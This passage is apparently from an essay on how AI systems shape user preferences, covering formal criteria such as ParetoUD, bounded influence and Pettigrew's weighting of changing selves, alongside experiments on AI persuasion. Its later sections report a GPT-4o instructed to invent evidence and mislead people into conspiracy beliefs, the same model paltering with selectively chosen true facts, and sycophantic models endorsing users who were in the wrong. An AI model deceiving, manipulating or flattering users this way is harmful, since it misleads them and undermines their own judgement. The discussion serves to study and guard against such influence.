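Someone who wants to protect Bob from conversion and Derek from a miserable career must favour Bob's earlier evaluation and Derek's later one. The idealised standards are attractive because they could explain this difference. A calm, informed judge might agree with Bob's earlier self about the newspapers and with Derek's later, unhappy self about poetry.

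But nobody can put Bob into an ideal state and ask him what he thinks. A developer has to guess, and the guess may reflect the developer's opinions more than Bob's. Even if the developer knew exactly what the ideal Bob would want for himself, the real Bob might have different needs. A Bob who knew everything would have no use for a history book, though the real Bob might benefit from one. So the developer would have to work out what the ideal Bob would want for the real Bob, which is harder to guess.

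People could also disagree about what the ideal state is. Brandt's observer is calm, but someone might think anger helps people see an injustice. Yudkowsky's standard depends partly on who we wish we were, and converted Bob may wish to be more suspicious than he is. Natural Bob and converted Bob might end up as the same person if both were given more knowledge and intelligence, but nobody has shown that they would.

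### Telling a mistake from a preference

A developer who watches what Bob does still has to guess which of his choices are mistakes before correcting for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that behaviour alone cannot settle this. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

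Suppose Bob opens a conspiracy video every evening. At least three pairs fit:

- He likes the videos and picks what he likes best.
- He hates the videos and reliably picks what he hates most.
- He has no preferences at all and opens them automatically.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching Bob for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what he would do in every situation. Asking him doesn't obviously help either, since his answers are more behaviour to interpret.

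Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, fails here too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The absurd explanations are among the simplest because they need little more than a description of Bob's behaviour, whereas a sensible one must also describe how his biases work. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which Bob wants the opposite things and plans against his own wants. This part of the argument is less formal than the first because it relies on agreement about what counts as a reasonable programming language.

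Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers must add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err. They don't think this is hopeless, because people often agree about who is being irrational and so must already share some of these assumptions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. An AI that assumed this would give more weight to choices people made after longer thought. This could help it discount the videos Bob clicks on at midnight, but it would help much less if Bob had been converted and had spent six months carefully studying the theory.

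A developer may end up with a standard without choosing one. Carroll and colleagues say that training on ratings from many people in many states of mind roughly amounts to using a privileged reward that mixes all their evaluations. They think this mixture is unlikely to strike the right balance by accident.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable and discusses people who come to want less because they can get less. Preferences that change in this way are called adaptive preferences, and people typically don't intend the change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite similar work by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on how people's preferences adjust to what is available to them, including in oppressive conditions. If someone in such conditions reports being satisfied,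 they may only have stopped hoping for more.

If the fox believes the grapes are sour, correct-belief scoring handles his case easily, because the grapes are sweet and he is missing something he would enjoy. It is less helpful if he knows they are sweet but has stopped wanting them, because he has no false belief to correct.

However, adapting to circumstances is often sensible. Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A runner who ruins a knee and comes to love swimming seems to be an example. For Bruckner, whether such a preference is rational depends on the person's own appraisal of it.

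*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* is more critical of some cases. It argues that people can make an error in reasoning by changing the meaning of the reasons behind a new preference. For instance, a man who wanted a promotion because he valued success might miss out on it and decide that success means leaving work at five, without noticing that he has changed what he means by success.

Alice's contentment looks like an adaptive preference, but it differs from the runner's. He could no longer run, so giving up the wish spared him years of frustration. Alice could still have eaten well, and she stopped minding that she didn't because her assistant had soothed her.

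Bruckner's test is therefore more convincing for the runner than for Alice. If she approves of her new attitude, the assistant may have shaped that approval too. Someone who judges by outcomes can instead look at her blood tests and ask whether a healthier life was available to her.

### Changes that involve no mistake

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call alignment with informed preferences "a partial solution". It works when people's preferences change because they have learned something. But people can also change what they value by choice, through gradual drift or after a transformative experience. Their new preferences may then be no more informed or rational than the old ones. The view offers more guidance on some of these changes than on others.

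Suppose a recommender system led Finley to love jazz. If Finley enjoys the music, believes nothing false and harms nobody, a person who judges by outcomes has little to object to. Any objection would have to be about how the company treated Finley.

Religious faith is harder because it usually includes claims about what exists. If an AI converted a user to a religion, a developer applying correct-belief scoring would need to decide whether God exists. Few people would want a technology company to build its answer into an assistant. The developer could leave that question out and still consider how the conversion affected the user's friendships, health and finances, but the user may think these effects are the least important part of converting.

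A nurse who is thinking of becoming a sculptor may know exactly what each job pays and what the days are like, and still find it difficult to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some options are good in such different ways that neither is better, yet they aren't equal. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They warn against AI systems that are programmed to treat particular careers as best and so steer people into them when those people have not yet formed a preference.

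A defender could list things that make a life go well, such as health, friendship and achievement, and judge the change by those. This would explain what is wrong with pushing Derek to keep writing poetry when he is miserable. The list helps the nurse less, because people who accept it can still rank its items differently, and she may be trying to decide how to rank them.

### Situational disempowerment

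A more modest version of the view uses an outside standard for facts but leaves values to the user. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that any of the following is true:

1. The person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate.
2. The person's value judgements are inauthentic, meaning that they don't reflect the person's own values.
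3. The person's actions, or actions taken on the person's behalf, are misaligned with those values.

An interaction with an AI is disempowering to the extent that it moves someone in any of these directions. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland when endangered species live there. It might leave her factual beliefs unchanged but pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment. Or she might understand and value the forest but submit a public comment she asked the AI to write, which misstates her position.

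Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences. They think people must discover these for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own judgements risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. Under their definition, a developer therefore can't choose a privileged set of values for Bob. They also don't count every change or loss as harmful. For example, someone who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is, by their standard, no less empowered.

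Authentic values aren't enough, because a person can follow them while badly misunderstanding the situation. Bob does this when he stops taking his heart medicine. By the first part of the definition, the AI has disempowered him even though he is grateful.

The three parts rely on the user's own report to different degrees.

| Part | What an observer can check independently | What usually has to come from the user |
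|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate beliefs | Whether the belief is true | What the user believes |
| Inauthentic value judgements | How the AI argued or applied pressure | What the user's deeper values are |
| Actions contrary to values | What the user did, or what the AI wrote | Whether it fits the user's values |

Only the first part can show that something went wrong without using a standard taken from the user. The other two judge people by their own values, so they are hard to apply if the AI has changed those values deeply. If the woman now sincerely ranks jobs above forests in every part of her life, the definition doesn't settle whether her new judgement is inauthentic or her values have changed.

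Chat transcripts seldom reveal people's deeper values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measure *potential* disempowerment, meaning that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, judgements or actions. They compare this with a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a risk even when the doctor uses it well. They treat expressions of regret and actions based on false beliefs as signs of actual harm, but stress that disempowerment may have happened even when neither appears. This matters especially for people like Bob, because a user who stays convinced will see nothing to regret.

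### Whether preferences should be the target at all

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who include Micah Carroll, think it is a mistake to start by looking for the right set of preferences. A preference ranks options but doesn't include the reasons for the ranking. People construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, health and beauty. Natural Bob's 10 and converted Bob's 100 result from such reasoning, and comparing the numbers doesn't show whether the reasoning was good.

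Kanwal and Tran make the related argument that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets their agreement by shaping what they want. They add that it is unclear which layer of a person's preferences should have authority.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI with the standards of its role. For a general-purpose assistant, this means asking what a good assistant would do. They suggest that a good assistant would remain uncertain about what the user wants, and would help with hard choices without pretending to know the best option. It would let the user's values develop without manipulating or restricting them. It would also respect other people, so it might try to dissuade a user who wanted to hurt someone in anger, and might refuse to cause harm directly.

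They argue that current training already works partly in this way. In RLHF, developers often ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than what the raters want for themselves. The ratings are then evidence about a standard rather than the standard itself.

This proposal gives a plausible answer about Bob. A good assistant wouldn't tell him falsehoods, for much the same reason that a good history teacher wouldn't invent a massacre to please a class, and neither needs to predict who will be grateful. The proposal also deals directly with harm to third parties. But it gives less guidance about Diana, because good personal trainers disagree about how hard to push a client who has asked them to stop. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that they haven't given a complete standard, and think society will have to agree on one.

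### Who decides what is true

Any version of this view that relies on truth needs someone to judge what is true. That is easy for the claim that a well-tested heart medicine is poisonous, but harder for conspiracy theories, because some have been correct, such as the suspicion that people close to President Nixon were covering up the Watergate burglary. An AI that dismissed every conspiracy theory would have talked people out of that true belief.

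The developer is an obvious candidate for the job, but it has a stake in the answer, especially when a theory is about its own industry or a government that regulates it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any company able to build a powerful AI could make it impartially benevolent, because companies answer to investors and national laws. They fear the creators' values would dominate.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out a problem with leaving the decision to a majority of raters. If most raters miss certain kinds of discrimination, a system trained on their judgements of harm will almost certainly cause harm. The researchers suggest giving more weight to the people the harm would affect most, who also tend to know more about it. More generally, they want everyone with a stake in an AI system to help negotiate its standards. This is a reasonable way to decide how an assistant should behave,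 but agreement among stakeholders can't settle factual questions, such as whether a burglary was part of a plot.

A developer could limit the damage by having the AI show its evidence, express no more confidence than the evidence supports, and leave contested questions open. The AI would then rely on the developer's view of the truth mainly where the evidence is strong. Some errors would remain, and one company's error could reach millions of users at once. Those users would believe the AI had corrected them, so their later approval would not alert the company to the error.

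## Compromises between the earlier and the later self

A designer who doesn't want to choose between natural Bob and converted Bob can try to take both their views into account. The AI might influence Bob only in ways that both would accept, or maximise an average of their evaluations. The designer could also leave their disagreement unresolved and limit how far the AI may shift Bob's beliefs and preferences from what they would otherwise have been.

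### Influence that every self accepts

Carroll and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Write EU_θ(π) for the expected total of policy π under the reward function that goes with cognitive state θ. The condition is then:

- **Unambiguous desirability:** EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing) for every reachable θ

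A cognitive state is reachable if at least one policy open to the AI gives it some chance of occurring.

Doing nothing always passes this test, so the test alone would never require the AI to help anyone. Carroll and colleagues therefore also require the AI to pick a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good under every reward function and better under at least one. They call the combined rule *ParetoUD*.

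The rule's main attraction is that nobody has to decide which influence is legitimate. It also needs no common scale, because it compares each self's scores only with that self's other scores. Multiplying natural Bob's scores by 20 reversed the result under real-time reward, but it doesn't change the result under this rule.

Each step on which the AI influences Bob lowers natural Bob's total by 110 points compared with inaction, so only doing nothing passes the test. The same is true if Bob is already a believer when he meets the AI, because natural Bob is still reachable and still objects. ParetoUD therefore avoids the lock-in that initial reward caused. Diana has the same payoffs, so her trainer must also do nothing, which leaves her on the couch.

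Some influence does pass the test. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can persuade Taylor to take up either career, or it can do nothing.

| Taylor's state of mind | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Worst | Joint best | Joint best |
| Cook | Worst | Best | In between |
| Teacher | Worst | In between | Best |

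Every possible Taylor prefers either career to staying stuck, so ParetoUD requires the AI to act, but it doesn't determine which career the AI should favor. Carroll and colleagues break such ties arbitrarily, and suggest that later work could look for a fairer way to share the gains among the selves. In the meantime, a company could pick the career whose training courses it sells, and Taylor would end up agreeing with the choice.

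ParetoUD is also less even-handed than it sounds, because a self can veto influence but not inaction. Energised Diana scores every idle step at −100 but cannot veto any of them. In Bob's case, natural Bob's preferences still decide the outcome. A defender can reply that if the AI leaves Bob alone, converted Bob never exists, so nobody has a complaint. This reply is reasonable, but it applies equally well to Diana.

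Which selves have a veto depends on what the AI can do. Suppose an update gives Diana's trainer the power to turn her into someone who despises exercise. The trainer never uses this power, but the exercise-hating Diana is now one of her possible selves and can veto nudges that every other Diana would welcome. A more capable system could have more such selves to satisfy. A designer could instead consult only the selves that would exist under the proposed policy or under inaction, which would still protect Bob.

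In one case the rule seems too permissive. ParetoUD allows the AI to make a man anxious about dehydration so that he drinks the two units of water a day he first wanted. His anxiety lowers all his scores by the same amount, including his score for inaction, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Two units are better than one by both his original standard and his anxious one, but he is more dissatisfied than he was when he drank less. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. They say that the rule guarantees no harm to any self, which is true if harm means doing worse than inaction by that self's own standard. However, the rule doesn't guarantee that the person will end up more content.

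### Forbidding influence altogether

Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, *constrained real-time reward*. The AI maximises the person's evaluations at each moment, but only among policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been:

- **Constrained real-time reward:** maximise the expected sum over all steps of R_θₜ(step t), using only policies under which every sequence of cognitive states is as likely as it would be if the AI did nothing

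The reasoning is that real-time reward is a plausible aim once the AI can't raise its score by changing the person who scores it. Unlike Farquhar and colleagues' method, this rule also forbids accidental influence.

Bob's AI must again do nothing, and so must Diana's trainer. Taylor now gets no help either, even though every possible version of Taylor wants some. The AI also may not stop Bob's brother from converting him, because preventing a change counts as influence. Once the brother has converted him, the AI could earn reward by showing Bob conspiracy theories, as long as they didn't change him further.

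In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction is the only optimal policy under this rule. An assistant could still do some useful things, such as sorting files or turning down the heating, if they didn't affect how the user thinks or feels. But a cognitive state includes beliefs, so the rule, read literally, would forbid telling Bob that his train is cancelled. A designer could make an exception for ordinary information, but would then have to say what counts as ordinary. This is hard to settle because many conspiracy theorists think they are only passing on information.

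### Weighing the selves

An average avoids these vetoes. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) proposes that people facing a choice that may change their values should think of themselves as a group made up of their past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the group.

Pettigrew gives the example of Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. With her present values, she would find police work frustrating. But if she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and would then find the job very slightly more satisfying than she would now find conservation work. Pettigrew thinks that neither her present values nor her future ones should decide her choice alone.

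Under his rule, Aneri uses her present beliefs to judge how likely each course of events is. All her selves want accurate beliefs, so none of them can complain if she relies on her best current evidence. They could complain if she used only her present values, so she takes a weighted average of the values that her different selves would have:

- **Value of an option:** the sum, over each possible course of events s, of P(s) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)]

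Here P(s) is the probability she now gives to s if she takes the option, Uᵢ(s) is how much her self at time i values s, and the weights α are non-negative and add up to 1.

The simplest way to apply this to Bob is to give natural Bob a weight of w and influenced Bob a weight of 1 − w, whatever the AI does. With the usual scores, each step of steady influence is worth −100w + 100(1 − w), or 100 − 200w. Each step of inaction is worth 10w − 100(1 − w), or 110w − 100. Influence scores higher whenever w is below about 0.65, so it can be favoured even when natural Bob has 60 per cent of the weight.

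However, Pettigrew averages only over the selves that exist in a given course of events. If the AI leaves Bob alone, influenced Bob never exists, so each idle step is worth the 10 that natural Bob assigns it. Influencing him then has the higher value only if 100 − 200w is greater than 10, that is, if w is below 0.45.

| Weight on natural Bob | Influence | Inaction, both Bobs counted | Inaction, only natural Bob counted |
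|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 | −56 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −45 | 10 |
| 0.6 | −20 | −34 | 10 |
| 0.7 | −40 | −23 | 10 |

With equal weights, the AI should convert Bob if merely possible selves count and leave him alone if they don't. Compromise weights therefore don't produce a compromise policy. When both Bobs count throughout, each extra act of influence adds or subtracts the same amount, so the best policy is to influence him constantly or never, except at the exact threshold where influence adds nothing.

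The choice of weight therefore decides the case, but Pettigrew thinks rationality places hardly any constraints on it, and that the constraints he does find are closer to moral ones. He suggests that people may reasonably give more weight to selves with whom they share more memories, beliefs and values, or to a past self whose sacrifices they now benefit from. He rejects the view that past selves must always count for nothing. He also denies that all selves must count equally, because equal weights could alienate people from their own decisions.

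These suggestions are for someone deciding about their own life. If a company applied them to Bob, it would have to decide which Bob sets the weights. Natural Bob has little in common with the believer he might become, so he could reasonably give himself most of the weight, and converted Bob could do the same. Carroll and colleagues warn that reassessing the weights at every decision could lead to inconsistent plans. For example, an AI might leave Bob alone on Monday because natural Bob's weight is 0.8. If his brother then converts him on Tuesday and the weights reverse, the AI might start feeding him conspiracy theories on Wednesday.

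They also doubt that a person's weights and scores can be separated. Natural Bob's −100 covers steps at which he is already a believer, so it may reflect how much he cares about what that believer would want. In that case, weighting his scores again would count the same concern twice.

The weights also can't be interpreted without a common scale for the two Bobs' scores, so a designer who says only that natural Bob has "half the weight" hasn't said anything definite. Multiplying natural Bob's scores by 20 lowers the first threshold from 65 per cent to about 8 per cent. Setting each Bob's worst option at 0 and his best at 1 makes the threshold exactly 50 per cent. Pettigrew spends a chapter on how the values of different selves might be compared.

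Pettigrew also concedes that his rule can give different answers when the same choice is described in more or less detail. Someone thinking of adopting might treat becoming a parent as one outcome, or might treat becoming the parent of an introvert and of an extrovert as two. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the person's selves would ever care about. A developer would need to do this for every kind of person each user might become.

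Pettigrew is also unwilling to let people's preferences about their own values settle the matter, because he thinks this would give those preferences a veto over everything else the person values. Strohmaier (2021), in a review also called *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that the idea deserves more than the three pages Pettigrew gives it. It might help with another of Pettigrew's examples, Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it slightly less. Spending time with a more frivolous friend would change him in a way he already hopes for. A wish like this, which Natural Bob lacks, could be a reason to give the later self more weight without deciding the case.

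According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew moves closer to unanimity in his later work on nudging, from 2022, where he suggests that a nudge is acceptable if people agree both before and after it that it is beneficial. Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as generalising this test to long sequences of AI actions.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran think that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction too often to be useful. They regard influence on people's preferences as natural and unavoidable, and one of their proposals, *bounded influence*, limits its size. The designer chooses a reference policy, which might be minimal intervention, and a way of measuring the distance d between two sets of preferences. The AI must then satisfy two limits:

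- **Distance at time t:** Δ(t) = d(the person's average preferences at t under the AI's policy, their average preferences at t under the reference policy)
- **Total budget:** Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B
- **Cap at each step:** Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

The averages are over the possible outcomes. Suppose a student's interest in politics would have stayed at 50 on a 100-point scale without influence, and an AI raises it by one point a week for ten weeks. The weekly distances from 50 run from 1 to 10 and use up 55 points of the budget. If the AI had raised it by ten points in the first week and it had stayed there, the total would have been 100.

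Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on how fast preferences change, but their formula limits how far the student may be from the reference path at any time. With a cap of 2, the gradual change would break the rule in the third week, although the student never moved by more than a point in any week. The rule would therefore stop slow indoctrination better than a limit on speed would, as long as the designer doesn't keep restarting the reference path from the student's current position.

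The total budget adds up the distance at every step, so a lasting change from education keeps using the budget after the teaching has stopped. A love of reading that a child keeps for years uses far more of the budget than a craze that is over in a month, yet most parents would prefer the love of reading.

Comparing averages also misses some influence. If an AI were equally likely to push a user ten points to the left or to the right, the average would not change, so the formula would show no influence. The stricter rule that Carroll and colleagues propose would detect this influence because it compares the probabilities of all the ways the user might develop.

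Distance alone doesn't distinguish good teaching from indoctrination. A tutor who gets a pupil to care about evidence and a chatbot that gets her to distrust every newspaper might move her equally far. Kanwal and Tran rely on their other requirements to separate the two. One of these, *epistemic integrity*, is that factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences should not be expected to grow. This would rule out the chatbot if it misled her. But the requirement covers only factual error, not moral disagreement, so a chatbot that slowly made her devoted to a political party without telling her anything false could still pass. Her later endorsement wouldn't reveal a problem either, because people who become devoted to a party usually approve of the change.

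The choice of reference policy can separate the cases too. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor. If an AI tutor changes its pupils as a good human tutor would, it uses none of its budget, however much they change. This seems sensible, but it depends mostly on the judgement that a good tutor's influence is acceptable. A political party could just as easily compare its chatbot with its best human recruiter.

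A limit can still be useful when nobody knows whether a change is good. Slower change gives people time to talk to friends, read something else and notice that they are changing. It also reduces the damage if the developer has misjudged what is good for them. Kanwal and Tran leave the budget, the cap and the distance measure open, and say setting them will take both evidence and value judgements.

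### The cost of leaving people as they are

All the rules that restrict influence can also block beneficial influence, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. ParetoUD, for example, would severely limit what a therapist could say. Under this rule, Charlie's chatbot may not challenge his unhealthy patterns of thought if his present self would rather keep them, and it may not encourage them if a recovered Charlie would object.

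ParetoUD can prohibit influence even when the user has asked for it. A pupil who signs up to learn French may want to learn it now and be glad of it in a year. But she could also become bored during the course and want to stop, and under ParetoUD that possible preference is enough to rule out the whole course.

A later self can also object because she has grown. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't, because the book won't meet them. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. An AI writing coach following ParetoUD couldn't encourage her to write the book, because the Cheragh with higher standards would veto it, even though she would also regret not writing it.

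Kanwal and Tran also think a baseline of no intervention is not enough when someone's existing path already involves serious harm, such as addiction or violence. An AI might then need to intervene to preserve the person's agency, and it might have to move them far from that path.

The defence of inaction is strongest where the selves disagree as sharply as Bob's do. Carroll and colleagues consider it desirable to leave Bob alone and to leave Derek out of poetry. They suggest that developers who can find no action that passes the unanimity test ask whether to build the system at all. A feed that can make money only by converting people like Bob may be a bad product. Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that all assistants should be this cautious. They see a trade-off between helping only where everyone agrees and making contested judgements about which influence is acceptable, and note that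 people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that resolves this trade-off.

Sharp disagreement alone doesn't justify inaction, though. The climber with altitude sickness can have the same scores as Bob, and ParetoUD would leave her sitting in the snow because her confused self wants to stay there. Bob loses nothing he wants if the AI leaves him alone, and he can still look up conspiracy theories if he becomes curious about them next year, but the climber may not live long enough to change her mind. A designer who makes inaction the default therefore needs to know what will happen to the person if the AI does nothing, and whether anyone could fix it later.

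## What users' approval after being influenced shows

How much Bob's gratitude after his conversion should count is partly a factual question. If people nearly always complained about influence that had harmed them, a developer could rely on users' approval in practice without first settling whose judgement should count.

Approval is evidence of benefit only if it is more common after helpful influence than after harmful influence. Its strength depends on the ratio between the two:

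- **Odds that the influence helped, given approval** = odds beforehand × (share who approve after helpful influence ÷ share who approve after harmful influence)

Suppose a developer thinks a certain kind of conversation is as likely to help users as to harm them. If 80 per cent of users approve when it helps and 40 per cent approve when it harms, a conversation that a user approves of is twice as likely to have helped as to have harmed. If 80 per cent approve in both cases, the developer learns nothing from a user's approval about whether the conversation helped, even if the approval is sincere.

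Researchers have mostly measured how much people like an AI and what they believe or prefer after it influences them. People can like an AI, or hold the view it gave them, without endorsing the change.

### Conversations that promote a conspiracy theory

The experiments closest to Bob's conversion come from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), whose paper first appeared as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. They included only people whose confidence in the theory was between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale, so everyone started out undecided, unlike Natural Bob, who has already made up his mind and refused.

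In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Participants typically sent four or five messages and finished in about five minutes. One participant was initially 49 per cent confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. By the end, the participant was 99 per cent confident and wanted everyone to stand up to those in power.

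| Average result in the first experiment | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief (100-point scale) | About +14 | About −12 |
| Strength of the AI's arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Collaborative rather than adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Change in trust in AI (7-point scale) | +0.51 | +0.37 |

The two groups' beliefs moved by similar amounts, but participants gave better ratings to the AI that argued for the theory. They thought its arguments were stronger and found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. They rated the two AIs as about equally unbiased. In the second experiment, 814 people used the ordinary GPT-4o with its safeguards in place. The results were much the same, although the difference in trust was small. One sentence in the latest version of the paper reports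 higher ratings for the AI that argued against the theories when the experiments are combined. This conflicts with the paper's abstract and with the separate results of the first two experiments, which are safer to rely on.

Both AIs were about equally persuasive, so the difference in ratings is hard to explain by people's tendency to think an argument is strong if it has just persuaded them. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so an AI that argued for a theory affirmed their judgement and an AI that argued against it challenged them. If so, the ratings partly reflect how pleasant it is to hear that one's suspicions were justified.

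Participants gave the less accurate AI higher ratings. The researchers had another AI system check the factual claims and score their accuracy from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the average was 70 when the AI argued for a theory and 79 when it argued against one. This comparison is useful because believing a theory more strongly is not always a mistake. Some participants chose theories that may be true, such as that COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

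The difference in ratings was modest, and many people in both groups rated the AI highly. If ratings of argument strength roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group whose AI promoted a theory would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 59 per cent of the time. By the ratio above, a high rating changes the odds only slightly, and in the wrong direction.

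The participants rated a conversation they had just finished, and nobody asked them whether they were glad to have changed their minds. These results therefore show that people can like an AI that has misled them, but not that they would endorse its effect on their beliefs.

### What a correction changes

Everyone whose AI had argued for a theory received a correction before leaving. They read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a second AI, which rebutted the false claims from the first conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by more than 17 points after the correction and ended nearly 6 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, it ended about 3 points below where it had started.

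This suggests that disclosure may help. The participants had come to find a theory more plausible and rated the AI's arguments highly, yet most did not keep their new view once they learned what had happened. Their earlier ratings would have been a poor guide to what they thought ten minutes later.

However, the correction included both a disclosure that the AI had misled participants and a conversation in which a second AI argued against the theory. That conversation was much like the ones that reduced belief in the other group, so it may have caused most of the drop in belief. Participants may also have reported less belief because the researchers had just told them they had heard false claims. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much disclosure alone would change people's minds.

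The participants had also held their new views for only a few minutes, whereas Bob might spend months reading about the plot and making friends who believe in it. By then, he might treat a correction as another part of the cover-up. Researchers can't easily test this, because they would have to leave people with false beliefs for months.

Participants rated the AI before the correction, and afterwards the researchers measured only their belief in the theory. A fall in belief doesn't show how participants felt about having been deceived. Someone who gave up the theory might have been angry, or might have been glad to learn how easily a confident machine can persuade people.

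A correction of this kind is also possible only if the AI made false claims. In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. The claims on both sides scored about 90 for accuracy. Among the 818 participants, belief rose by about 5 points when the AI argued for a theory and fell by about 11 when it argued against one. In about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to argue for the theory, the AI failed to do so. It often began by promoting the theory and ended up arguing against it as it introduced accurate facts, and belief fell by about 14 points in those conversations.

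One instruction removed most of the AI's ability to promote conspiracy theories while leaving its ability to argue against them, which is encouraging for developers. But its remaining ability to promote them came partly from true facts that were misleadingly chosen. Costello and colleagues compare this practice to "paltering", or misleading people with true statements. A list of the AI's false claims would not help someone misled in this way.

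### Trials that reduce conspiracy beliefs

Researchers can study lasting changes more easily when an AI talks people out of a conspiracy theory, because they have no duty to reverse the effect. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked more than 2,000 believers to describe a theory in their own words and give the evidence they thought supported it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

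Two months gives people time to look things up, talk to friends and hear the old arguments again. A new view that lasts through this is closer to a settled judgement than one reported at the end of a chat. But people have believed false theories about President Kennedy's assassination for decades, so how long a belief lasts is weak evidence that it is true. It also doesn't show whether the person endorses how they acquired the belief.

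Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether the approach works when few facts are available. They ran one experiment with 472 people in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and another with 1,042 people after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All participants held conspiratorial views about the event. Some discussed those views with an AI that tried to reduce their belief, some read a list of known facts, and some talked to an AI about something else.

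In both experiments, participants' belief in their own theory was about 7 points lower after the conversation about it than after the unrelated conversation. It was also about 6 points lower than among people who had read the list. The AI had fewer facts about the Trump shooting than AIs had in earlier trials on well-known theories, so it relied more on asking questions and urging caution while little was known. Many people would accept this kind of influence in advance, because the AI asks them to wait for evidence rather than adopt a particular view.

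The longer-term results were mixed. Two months after the first experiment, the researchers asked participants about a second attempt on Trump's life. Those who had talked to the AI about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second. About a month after the Kirk experiment, they asked about an attack on a church in Michigan and found no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about it, but general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower in the group that had talked to the AI about Kirk. Because these follow-ups concerned other events, they show whether the conversations had wider effects, not whether people kept their new view of the original shooting.

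People also seem fairly approving of conversations in which an AI corrects them. When the AI in Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' first experiment argued against a theory, participants still rated its arguments above the middle of the scale and trusted AI more afterward. But people approve at least as much of an AI that has misled them, which is a problem for using approval as evidence.

Users' approval may also depend on who they think they are talking to, even when the influence doesn't. According to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, a trial with 955 participants found that these conversations reduced such beliefs whether or not people knew they were talking to an AI.

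### Advice that takes the user's side

Changing someone's view of their own behaviour is more intimate than changing their mind about a public event. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. They found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In online posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's actions 51 per cent of the time.

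The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person online readers had blamed in one of four disputes. They then read a reply that either supported that person or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with an AI that either took their side or criticised them.

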